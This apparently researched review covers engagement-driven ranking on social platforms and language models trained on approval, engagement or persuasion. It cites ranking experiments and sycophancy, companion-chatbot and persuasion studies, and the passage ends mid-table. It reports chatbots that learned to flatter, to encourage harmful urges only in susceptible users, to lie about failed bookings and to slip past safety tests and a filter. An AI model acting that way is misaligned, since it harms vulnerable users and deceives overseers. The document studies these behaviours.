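Platforms do something similar when they keep whichever version of a ranker brings more users back. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that repeated training and tuning could favor manipulative long-term strategies even without reinforcement learning. The strength of this pressure on real platforms is unknown. A retention test shows that more people returned, but they may have done so because the videos were better, they had formed a habit or their tastes had changed.

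### Popularity loops that need no planning

The loop between ranking and popularity needs neither a planner nor selection among models. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, modeled a platform that ranks news by this score:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like or a share, and η is the weight the platform gives it. The model's assumptions are that people click more on items near the top, prefer items that match their views, and highlight more if their views are extreme. Raising η increases engagement, but it also moves extreme items up the list, where more people click on them. People then read less accurate news, and their reading becomes more polarized. Personalized lists add to the polarization but have little effect on accuracy.

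Germano and colleagues also looked for this effect in surveys from Italy and the United States. After Facebook gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions in 2018, people who relied on the internet for political news became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, compared with people who didn't. There is little other evidence on how a change for all users affected attitudes. But the two groups differ in many ways, and both countries held national elections that year, so other causes could explain part of the gap.

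*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that tested the loop on Americans recruited online. The researchers first reported the experiments in October 2025. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants saw a list of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions. They clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it.

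The first experiment, with 432 people, used lists in random order to check the model's assumptions:

- Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. Over a list of ten, this makes the top position more than twice as good as the bottom one.
- Centrists chose articles from their own position about twice as often as chance would predict, and people at the extremes about 1.5 times as often.
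- People on the extreme left liked or shared about 50% of the articles they clicked on, and people on the extreme right about 47%. For everyone else the figure was between 30% and 40%.

These differences matter when likes and shares carry a high weight. If a click is worth 1 point and a like or share adds 100, 100 clicks are worth 5,100 points when they come from people who like or share half of what they read, but only about 3,400 when they come from people who like or share a third.

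In the second experiment, with 1,534 people, each person's choices changed the list for the next. Half of the lists were neutral, ranked only by clicks and shown to everyone in the same order. In the others, a like or share added 100 points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people saw separate lists based only on their own group's choices. The experiment used 24 sets of lists, three for each combination of topic and ranking method, and about 253 people contributed to each set.

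The table shows the average position of articles, where 1 is the top.

| Articles | Neutral list | Left-leaning users' list | Right-leaning users' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Center | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

With the personalized lists, left-leaning and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, though the increase for climate change was not significant.

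This is causal evidence from human participants, but the researchers measured clicks, not attitudes. They also changed personalization and the reward for likes together. Personalization had the larger effect in their simulations, but no experiment has separated the two. Each combination had three sets of lists, so the significance tests rely on individual clicks, which aren't independent because each click affects later lists, though the results held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. The 100-point bonus is also very large, and participants only said what they would like or share.

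Each participant chose one article per topic, so nobody's tastes had time to change during the experiment. The lists became more extreme because the most active people moved articles up for everyone else in their group. On a real platform, a rise in extreme viewing could have the same cause, and creators who adapt to the ranking would add to the rise.

### Manipulation or learning?

If a recommender did change someone's tastes, people would still disagree about whether to call the change manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss four criteria for manipulation, none of which is enough to decide the question on its own.

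| Criterion | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the user increase the system's reward? | This is also true of software that chooses math exercises to help students learn |
| Intent | Does the system act on that incentive reliably, as if it were planning? | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | Is the user unaware of how the system influences them? | Few users understand any recommender |
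| Harm | Is the user worse off than they would have been otherwise? | Someone has to decide what "otherwise" means and which changes are bad |

The numbers in the 20-step example could be the same if the "provocative" items were astronomy lectures. A viewer might find the first few hard to follow, click on only 20% of them, and grow to like them as they learned more. The planner would then have led someone to enjoy astronomy, which the next-click ranker would never have shown them. A penalty for any departure from the user's original tastes would discourage the planner from showing either the lectures or the provocative posts.

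Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users directly whether they approve of a change, both in advance (for example, by asking how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month) and afterward. Asking in advance may rule out interests people don't yet know they could have. Asking afterward can be too permissive, because someone who has come to enjoy provocative posts may approve of the change as warmly as someone who has discovered astronomy.

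## What happens when feeds are ranked by something other than engagement?

During the 2024 US election, two research teams tested feeds that demoted hostile posts, promoted constructive ones or added news. In one experiment, participants' feelings towards the other party changed by about 2 points out of 100. In the other, the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, but they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Other researchers have let users choose which values their feeds promote, but have not tested how those feeds affect attitudes.

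### How to compute a different score

Bridging-based ranking favors posts that win approval from groups that usually disagree. An engagement score adds reactions together, so enthusiasm on one side can make up for dislike on the other. A bridging score can prevent this by counting only the lower of the two groups' ratings. The ratings below are made up and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score (the lower rating) |
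|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a Republican senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Plan to shorten waits at veterans' hospitals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The joke has the higher average but the lower bridging score. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that X uses the same idea to choose which Community Notes (user-written corrections to other people's posts) to display, and that Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments.

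A ranker can also subtract points for hostility. One of the formulas that Stray and colleagues tested was:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "bridging" is a text's average score for six qualities that Google's Perspective software detects: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It doesn't measure approval. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and us-versus-them language. "Toxicity" includes insults and threats.

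Suppose someone posts an angry story about an insurer that refused to pay for their treatment, and it scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity. Subtracting half of the persuasion and toxicity scores from the bridging score gives 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20. A polite question about choosing an insurer scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 0.35. The angry story would rank first on bridging alone, but the question ranks first when persuasion and toxicity count against a post.

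Value-based ranking lets users set how much each value counts in their feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model rates how strongly a post expresses each of 19 values, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies the ratings by the weights and adds the results to score the post. If a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and reputation to −1, a post about volunteers that rates 6 for caring and 2 for reputation scores 6 − 2 = 4. A colleague's award announcement that rates 6 for achievement and 1 for reputation scores 3 − 1 = 2.

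Survey-based ranking predicts how a user would answer a question about a post or video and adds that prediction to its ranking score, as YouTube does with its satisfaction surveys. Milli and colleagues built their stated-preference timelines using people's actual answers rather than predictions.

### Ten days of more or less hostility on X

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published the first of the two election experiments in *Science* in 2025. For ten days, a browser extension re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. It showed them either more or fewer posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*.

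People who saw less of this content became warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became colder, by about two degrees on the feeling thermometer. Because the effect ran in both directions, it is harder to attribute to the novelty of an altered feed.

The result does not necessarily contradict the Meta experiments of 2020, which found no effect on polarization, though Science Media Centre Spain presented it that way. The Meta researchers changed the order of posts, the number of reshares and the political leaning of sources, but did not target hostility. Walter Quattrociocchi, who also commented on the 2026 study of X's algorithm, made this point to the center. The effect may also have been too small for the Meta experiments to rule out. If the thermometer has a standard deviation (SD) of 35 points, the two-point effect is about 0.06 SD, and the experiment on like-minded sources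 could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more.

The study ran for ten days at the height of an election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, so it can't show how long the change lasts. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, added that it doesn't show whether the effect changes how people vote.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects last longer and extend to other platforms. Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues held a competition for alternative algorithms. They took three from the entries and added two of their own:

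- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by the six positive qualities alone.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the full formula above.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
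- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people in the final sample. A Chrome extension sent the first posts in each feed, usually up to 50, to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order. The control group's posts also went through the server but were returned unchanged, so nobody could tell the groups apart by how slowly the feed loaded.

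The table gives effects relative to the control group. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Minutes per day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
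| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

A drop of 0.027 SD is very small. If polarization follows a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed was less polarized than about 51% of the control group. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues point out that the US gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

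The gap can shrink because people feel warmer towards the other party or because they feel cooler towards their own. In this experiment, attitudes to the other party improved by 0.025 SD and attitudes to people's own party worsened by 0.028 SD, though neither change was significant by itself. About half of the reduction in the gap may therefore have come from people liking their own side less. The 1.5-point change in the gap is also hard to compare with the result on X, which was a change of about 2 points in feelings towards the other party.

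The user-experience index combines answers to four questions, including whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world in the previous two weeks. *Add News* reduced polarization the most but also worsened the index the most. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization almost as much without detectably worsening users' experience.

There was no detectable change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. Knowledge of the news didn't detectably improve either, even with *Add News*. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

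### How solid is the result?

The published effect on polarization has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 SD to just below zero, with a p-value of about 0.02. Because the researchers had planned ten primary outcomes, the strictest correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The user-experience result meets that threshold, but the polarization result does not. The thermometer result alone has a p-value of about 0.06, so the 1.5 points could be due to chance.

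However, four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization, so the researchers didn't pick the outcome after seeing the data. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rankers share one control group, and an unusual control group would push every estimate the same way.

The researchers planned in advance to combine the results from the five rankers, which gave them more data. The combined figure tests whether informed researchers can design feeds that reduce polarization on average, but it is little evidence about any one method. *Diverse Approval*, the ranker closest to the definition of bridging, had the smallest effect on polarization, and people spent about a sixth less time on X with it. The researchers conclude that bridging content can help society without necessarily hurting engagement, but most of the support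 for this comes from the other rankers. They also didn't systematically check the language model's predictions of what Democrats and Republicans would like, so *Diverse Approval*'s weak result may reflect poor predictions rather than a problem with the idea of bridging.

Pooling creates a further problem for the time figures. In the published results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. But the five rankers' separate effects on X average only 0.13 minutes. The published figures are almost identical to those for the two rankers based on Perspective alone, including the 0.32 rise on X. This is probably because these two started a month before the others. The statistical model compares people on the same date and at the same number of days from their start, so it may have had no control users to compare with the later groups. The polarization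 figure comes from a different model and matches the average of the five.

The rise on X is still interesting because X presumably tunes its feed for engagement. Time on X rose by between 0.15 and 0.48 minutes under four of the five rankers, and two of those increases were significant. Participants averaged about 3 minutes a day on X in the browser, so an extra 0.32 minutes is roughly 11%. Across the three platforms combined, time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant.

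Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers kept the 9,386 who completed a survey and left the extension installed for at least a week. Only 3,739 people, or 22% of those who installed it, responded to the final survey in January 2025. Dropout rates were about the same in every group, and changing the one-week requirement to two days or two weeks made little difference, so dropout is unlikely to have created the effect. But people who stay in such a study for months may react differently from those who leave.

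The low response also affects how long a period the result covers. The polarization estimate combines the final survey with one from the week before the election. Three of the rankers had started on Facebook only on 21 October, eight days before the pre-election survey opened. Even people with the earliest rankers had used them for only about four months by the final survey. The result therefore averages over weeks and months of use and does not measure attitudes after six months.

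The extension could change feeds only in desktop browsers, but most people use social media in phone apps. Participants had to report doing at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and they averaged only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser. Most probably also saw ordinary feeds on their phones, so re-ranking those feeds too might have a larger effect. But people who use social media on a computer may not be typical, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

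### Letting users choose the values

The two value-ranking studies, unlike the two election experiments, asked users what they wanted to see. They measured whether the controls worked, but not whether the feeds changed users' attitudes.

For the first experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed on X and ranked them by one of the values the person had rated highest. Participants saw the top 20 posts from this ranking next to the top 20 in X's order and chose which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized "preservation of nature" 90% of the time but "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others) only 47%.

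In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several. Users find it harder to tell whether the software has followed their instructions when they adjust more values. This matters because a company could offer such sliders but give them little influence over the feed.

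The order of posts in people's chosen feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with a rank correlation of 0.06. A random shuffle would also produce a correlation near zero, so this result doesn't show that people would have preferred the new feed. The researchers also re-ranked only posts that X had already selected for engagement.

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) let users choose from a library of 78 values to re-rank their X feeds. The library combined six lists, including psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a list of community values on Reddit. A browser extension re-ranked each feed in 5 to 10 seconds. Ten of the 12 users interviewed preferred the full library to a single list. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full library often promoted knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and demoted spam.

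People may ask for a feed that promotes wisdom and then stop opening the app. Participants in the experiment used the extension for only ten minutes, too short a time to show whether this happens. Kolluri and colleagues leave for later research whether people would go back to engagement ranking.

### Would authors game the new targets?

Goodhart's law applies to any target, including a well-meant one. Stray and colleagues planned to reward "nuance", but dropped the idea before their experiment began because the classifier mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used that score, commenters could have raised it by writing more.

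The other qualities have similar weaknesses. An author could add a personal story or a respectful phrase to a misleading post, and none of the six positive qualities measures whether a claim is true. Value-based ranking adds up ratings, so it favors posts that strongly express a user's chosen values. In the slider experiment, the re-ranked feeds expressed more of every value on average, including values most users hadn't tried to promote.

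Bridging scores based on real approval should be harder to game. A party can't raise the lower of the two ratings by asking its own supporters to like a post. It would need to win over opponents or create fake accounts that pass for them. *Diverse Approval* instead used a language model to predict approval, so an author would only have to write something the model predicted both sides would like.

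The experiments can't show how politicians and publishers would respond, because a few thousand users are too few for them to notice. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization further, because politicians and publishers would write more constructive posts to reach people. Political parties did adapt to Facebook's ranking after 2018, which supports the idea that they would respond. Whether they would become more constructive or just learn to sound that way depends on how well the classifiers can distinguish the two.

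### Who decides what a feed should reward?

Designers of alternative rankings make political choices even when they aim to be neutral. *Challenging Stereotypes* excluded strongly partisan posts and very pessimistic ones. The formula that demotes moral outrage would count against a patient's angry story about an insurer, even if every word was true. The researchers say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, but a classifier that scores a post's tone doesn't measure whether the anger is justified. Bridging also requires someone to decide which groups count. A ranker that promotes agreement between Democrats and Republicans may give little weight to an issue that matters mainly to a small minority within both parties.

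Letting users choose which values their feeds are ranked by avoids imposing one set of values on everyone, but users may use that choice to shut out other views. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far each person can move a value from what is typical for the population. Whoever sets the limits would then make part of the decision. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether a committee should control which values enter the library or whether anyone should be able to add one.

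For now, companies decide how to rank their feeds, and they are likely to reject a ranking that greatly reduces engagement, as Zuckerberg did in 2020. Lawmakers and courts can change which rankings companies may use. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create and to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. The profiling rule restricts the use of personal data but still allows ranking for engagement, so a platform could comply by offering everyone the same list of the most-liked posts. In 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok and Meta, partly over designs that may be addictive. In the United States, more than 30 states filed a joint federal lawsuit against Meta in October 2023, alleging that it designed features to keep young people on its platforms and misled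 the public about the harm.

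## What have language models learned when trained on approval, engagement or persuasion?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The company had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the update's training. A companion-app company lengthened conversations and brought more users back by choosing replies it predicted would keep people talking. Researchers made some chatbots more persuasive but slightly less accurate by selecting replies for their predicted effect on political opinions. Such influence seems to fade. In one follow-up, about a seventh of a chatbot's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months.

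### How a reward changes a model's answers

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its developer then trains it on example answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training software rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating combines several rewards, such as those for being correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each reward affects the finished model much as the weights in X's formula affect a feed. People can't rate millions of responses, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate or react to each one.

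Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. The language model generates several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N selection, and it works like the ranking stage of a recommender system, with replies instead of posts.

### Approval: the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

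OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that a single default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

In its longer explanation, from 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

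Suppose a user asks what ChatGPT thinks of a bad business plan. The numbers below are made up.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if the main reward counts for 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total if thumbs-up count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The main reward is higher for the honest reply in both cases. But once thumbs-up ratings make up more than a third of the total reward, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

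OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts reports a test of the same update without the thumbs-up reward. Users' ratings are therefore a likely cause of the sycophancy, but how much they contributed is unknown. The accounts also leave it unclear how new the practice was. In the shorter one, OpenAI describes thumbs-up ratings as a normal part of training, but in the longer one it says the update introduced them as an additional reward. According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe took this to be the first time the company had used such a reward and wrote that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

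### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behavior. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

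The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If the updated model had learned to win approval by flattering people, it should have done well on at least the first two measures. YouTube's live experiments had the same weakness.

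The testers' doubts were the only warning that didn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releasing models, treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release even if the A/B results are good, and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction should make brief flattery less rewarding, but in simulations of recommenders, long-term objectives have also rewarded changing users' tastes.

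The thumbs-up ratings came from real people, but the two accounts contain no measurements of what happened to them afterward. The sycophantic version was available for less than a week, and OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone who took the model's advice or accepted its praise was still affected after the rollback.

### How a model picked out 2% of its users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what training on thumbs-up ratings could do in the worst case. In each round, language models playing the users talked to a chatbot and rated it, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), can learn from separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs-up data, which rarely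 includes two answers to the same question.

The researchers prompted the simulated users to reward bad behavior in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or suggest not going |
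| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and has a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. It gave mostly harmless answers at first but learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Similar problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

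Because not every user of a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to take drugs, Williams and colleagues ran versions of the therapy experiment in which most users gave sensible ratings and as few as 2% rewarded harmful support. Each conversation began with background about the user, which hinted that the 2% were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior when the background hinted at gullibility or dependence, and to give appropriate advice otherwise. The result also held when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could learn from other cues.

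A calculation with invented figures shows why such a small group can affect training. Suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful replies and 30% of good ones, and everyone else gives one to 10% of harmful replies and 70% of good ones. The chatbot's overall approval would be:

- 69.2% if it always gives good advice
- 11.6% if it always gives harmful encouragement
- 70.4% if it encourages only the susceptible 2%.

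Targeting is the best strategy, so training moves towards it. But it raises overall approval by only 1.2 percentage points, so a company tracking that average would see a small improvement and no sign of harm. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained also treated users differently once it had inferred their leanings.

Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reliably detect the problem. The models' scores often stayed about the same, and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

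The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behavior, but in the booking experiment it led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This behavior was harder for the filter to detect.

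These results show what a model can learn from ratings that reward harm, but not how often real people give such ratings, because the researchers wrote the prompts that produced them. The model could also easily identify susceptible users because each conversation came with a description of the user. Assistants that remember earlier conversations may collect similar information, but in a less convenient form.

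The GPT-4o episode partly supports the warning. OpenAI added real users' ratings to its training, and the resulting model was too agreeable, which standard tests failed to detect. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither of its accounts describes a model that behaved well with most people and harmfully with a susceptible few. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. Because a model usually has little information about individual raters, it can learn tricks that work on people in general but has little chance to tailor them to one person.

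### Engagement: a chatbot trained to keep people talking

Companion chatbots were using engagement as a reward two years before the GPT-4o update. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe tests on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot's replies will talk for longer and are more likely to come back, an assumption close to YouTube's in 2012.

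The company started with GPT-J, an open language model, and used a version trained on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. For each user message, this model wrote four replies, and a much smaller reward model chose one. The reward model had been trained on what real users did next. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, and another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one.

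The table shows the results of a 30-day test on new users, compared with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All of these are relative increases. If 10% of users were active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. The margins of error on the day-30 figures are about 4.5 points, so predicting both reactions clearly did better than predicting only whether the user would keep talking. It may not have done better than predicting only requests for a different reply.

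The reward that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest people. Kleinberg and colleagues modeled this gap between session length and value. A user may send one more message because the reply was intriguing, or because it was so confusing that they had to ask what it meant. People may also return to a companion app out of loneliness.

Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings increased conversation length by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. About 84% of rated replies already had four stars, so the model had little to learn from. Predicting which replies would get at least two stars, or at least three, increased length by 9% to 10%. In other tests, rewards based on user behavior made conversations up to 70% longer.

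This is strong evidence that engagement can steer a chatbot, because the company randomly assigned thousands of real users and measured what they did. The effect on use lasted throughout the 30-day test and grew over that time relative to the chatbot without a reward model. But the paper is a company's account of its own product, and it is unfinished in places, with the letter X where some results should be. It does not measure whether users were happier, more isolated or more dependent on the app.

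Engagement can also influence a general assistant without being part of its training reward. OpenAI's A/B tests compare patterns of use as well as ratings, so a version that people use more has an advantage when the company decides what to release. If this happens with every update, it could have much the same effect as training for engagement, as can happen when platforms choose recommenders by retention. OpenAI hasn't said how much usage influenced its decision to release the April 2025 update.

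### Persuasion: choosing replies that change opinions

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, but a developer can also measure whether the reply changed their mind. Outcome-trained persuasion means training a model on measured changes in people's answers or behavior, without judging the quality of its arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study covered here, which was published in *Science* later that year.

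Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about political issues. They then exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For others, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table gives the results for two open models from Meta, with 8 billion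 and 405 billion parameters.

| Method | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

When a reward model selected its replies, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o version from August 2024, so a group without the resources of a major company could build a similar system. Selection added only 0.63 points on average to the effect of commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, possibly because each model's candidate replies were more alike, which would leave the reward model with less to choose from.

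The chatbot's reward came indirectly from real people. A reward model learned from participants' measured changes of opinion, then predicted the effect of new replies that nobody had read yet. The researchers tested the finished system on other people and confirmed that the predictions worked.

Personalization mattered much less than it does in recommender systems. Giving models information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. In these conversations, the best replies for one person were apparently close to the best for everyone. This is consistent with the simulated therapy experiment, where the researchers had built in two groups of users who wanted opposite things.

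### Why accuracy fell

The most persuasive models were those that made many factual claims. When instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, models moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. This instruction also made some of them less accurate. For GPT-4o's March 2025 version, the share of claims that the researchers' fact-checking software rated as accurate was 62% with the instruction and 78% with others. (The advice doesn't suit every model. A later comparison found that such instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so.)

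Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors more likely arose because a model asked for more facts runs out of reliable ones, and the reward doesn't penalize errors.

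The number of claims may explain only part of the gain from the reward model, however. Selection added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation, and across instructions each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The added claims would therefore account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is rough because the per-claim figure comes from comparing instructions, not replies, but it suggests that the reward model also favored other features of persuasive replies, such as better-chosen arguments.

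Selection reduced accuracy slightly, but the loss was much larger in the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training. These produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

A similar trade-off appeared between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training at OpenAI. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or whether persuasion played any part, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

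When the researchers contacted some participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The conversations in that experiment took place before any persuasion training, so the follow-up doesn't show whether the extra 2.32 points from selection would have lasted.

### Simulated customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience of 20 fictional people played by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

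For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages and each audience member chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's written comments on both messages. These comments can show which parts of a pitch worked. The trained models beat the originals in most head-to-head comparisons, with win rates between 50.5% and 57.5% for the version that used comments.

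GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows how often it found some before and after training with comments.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
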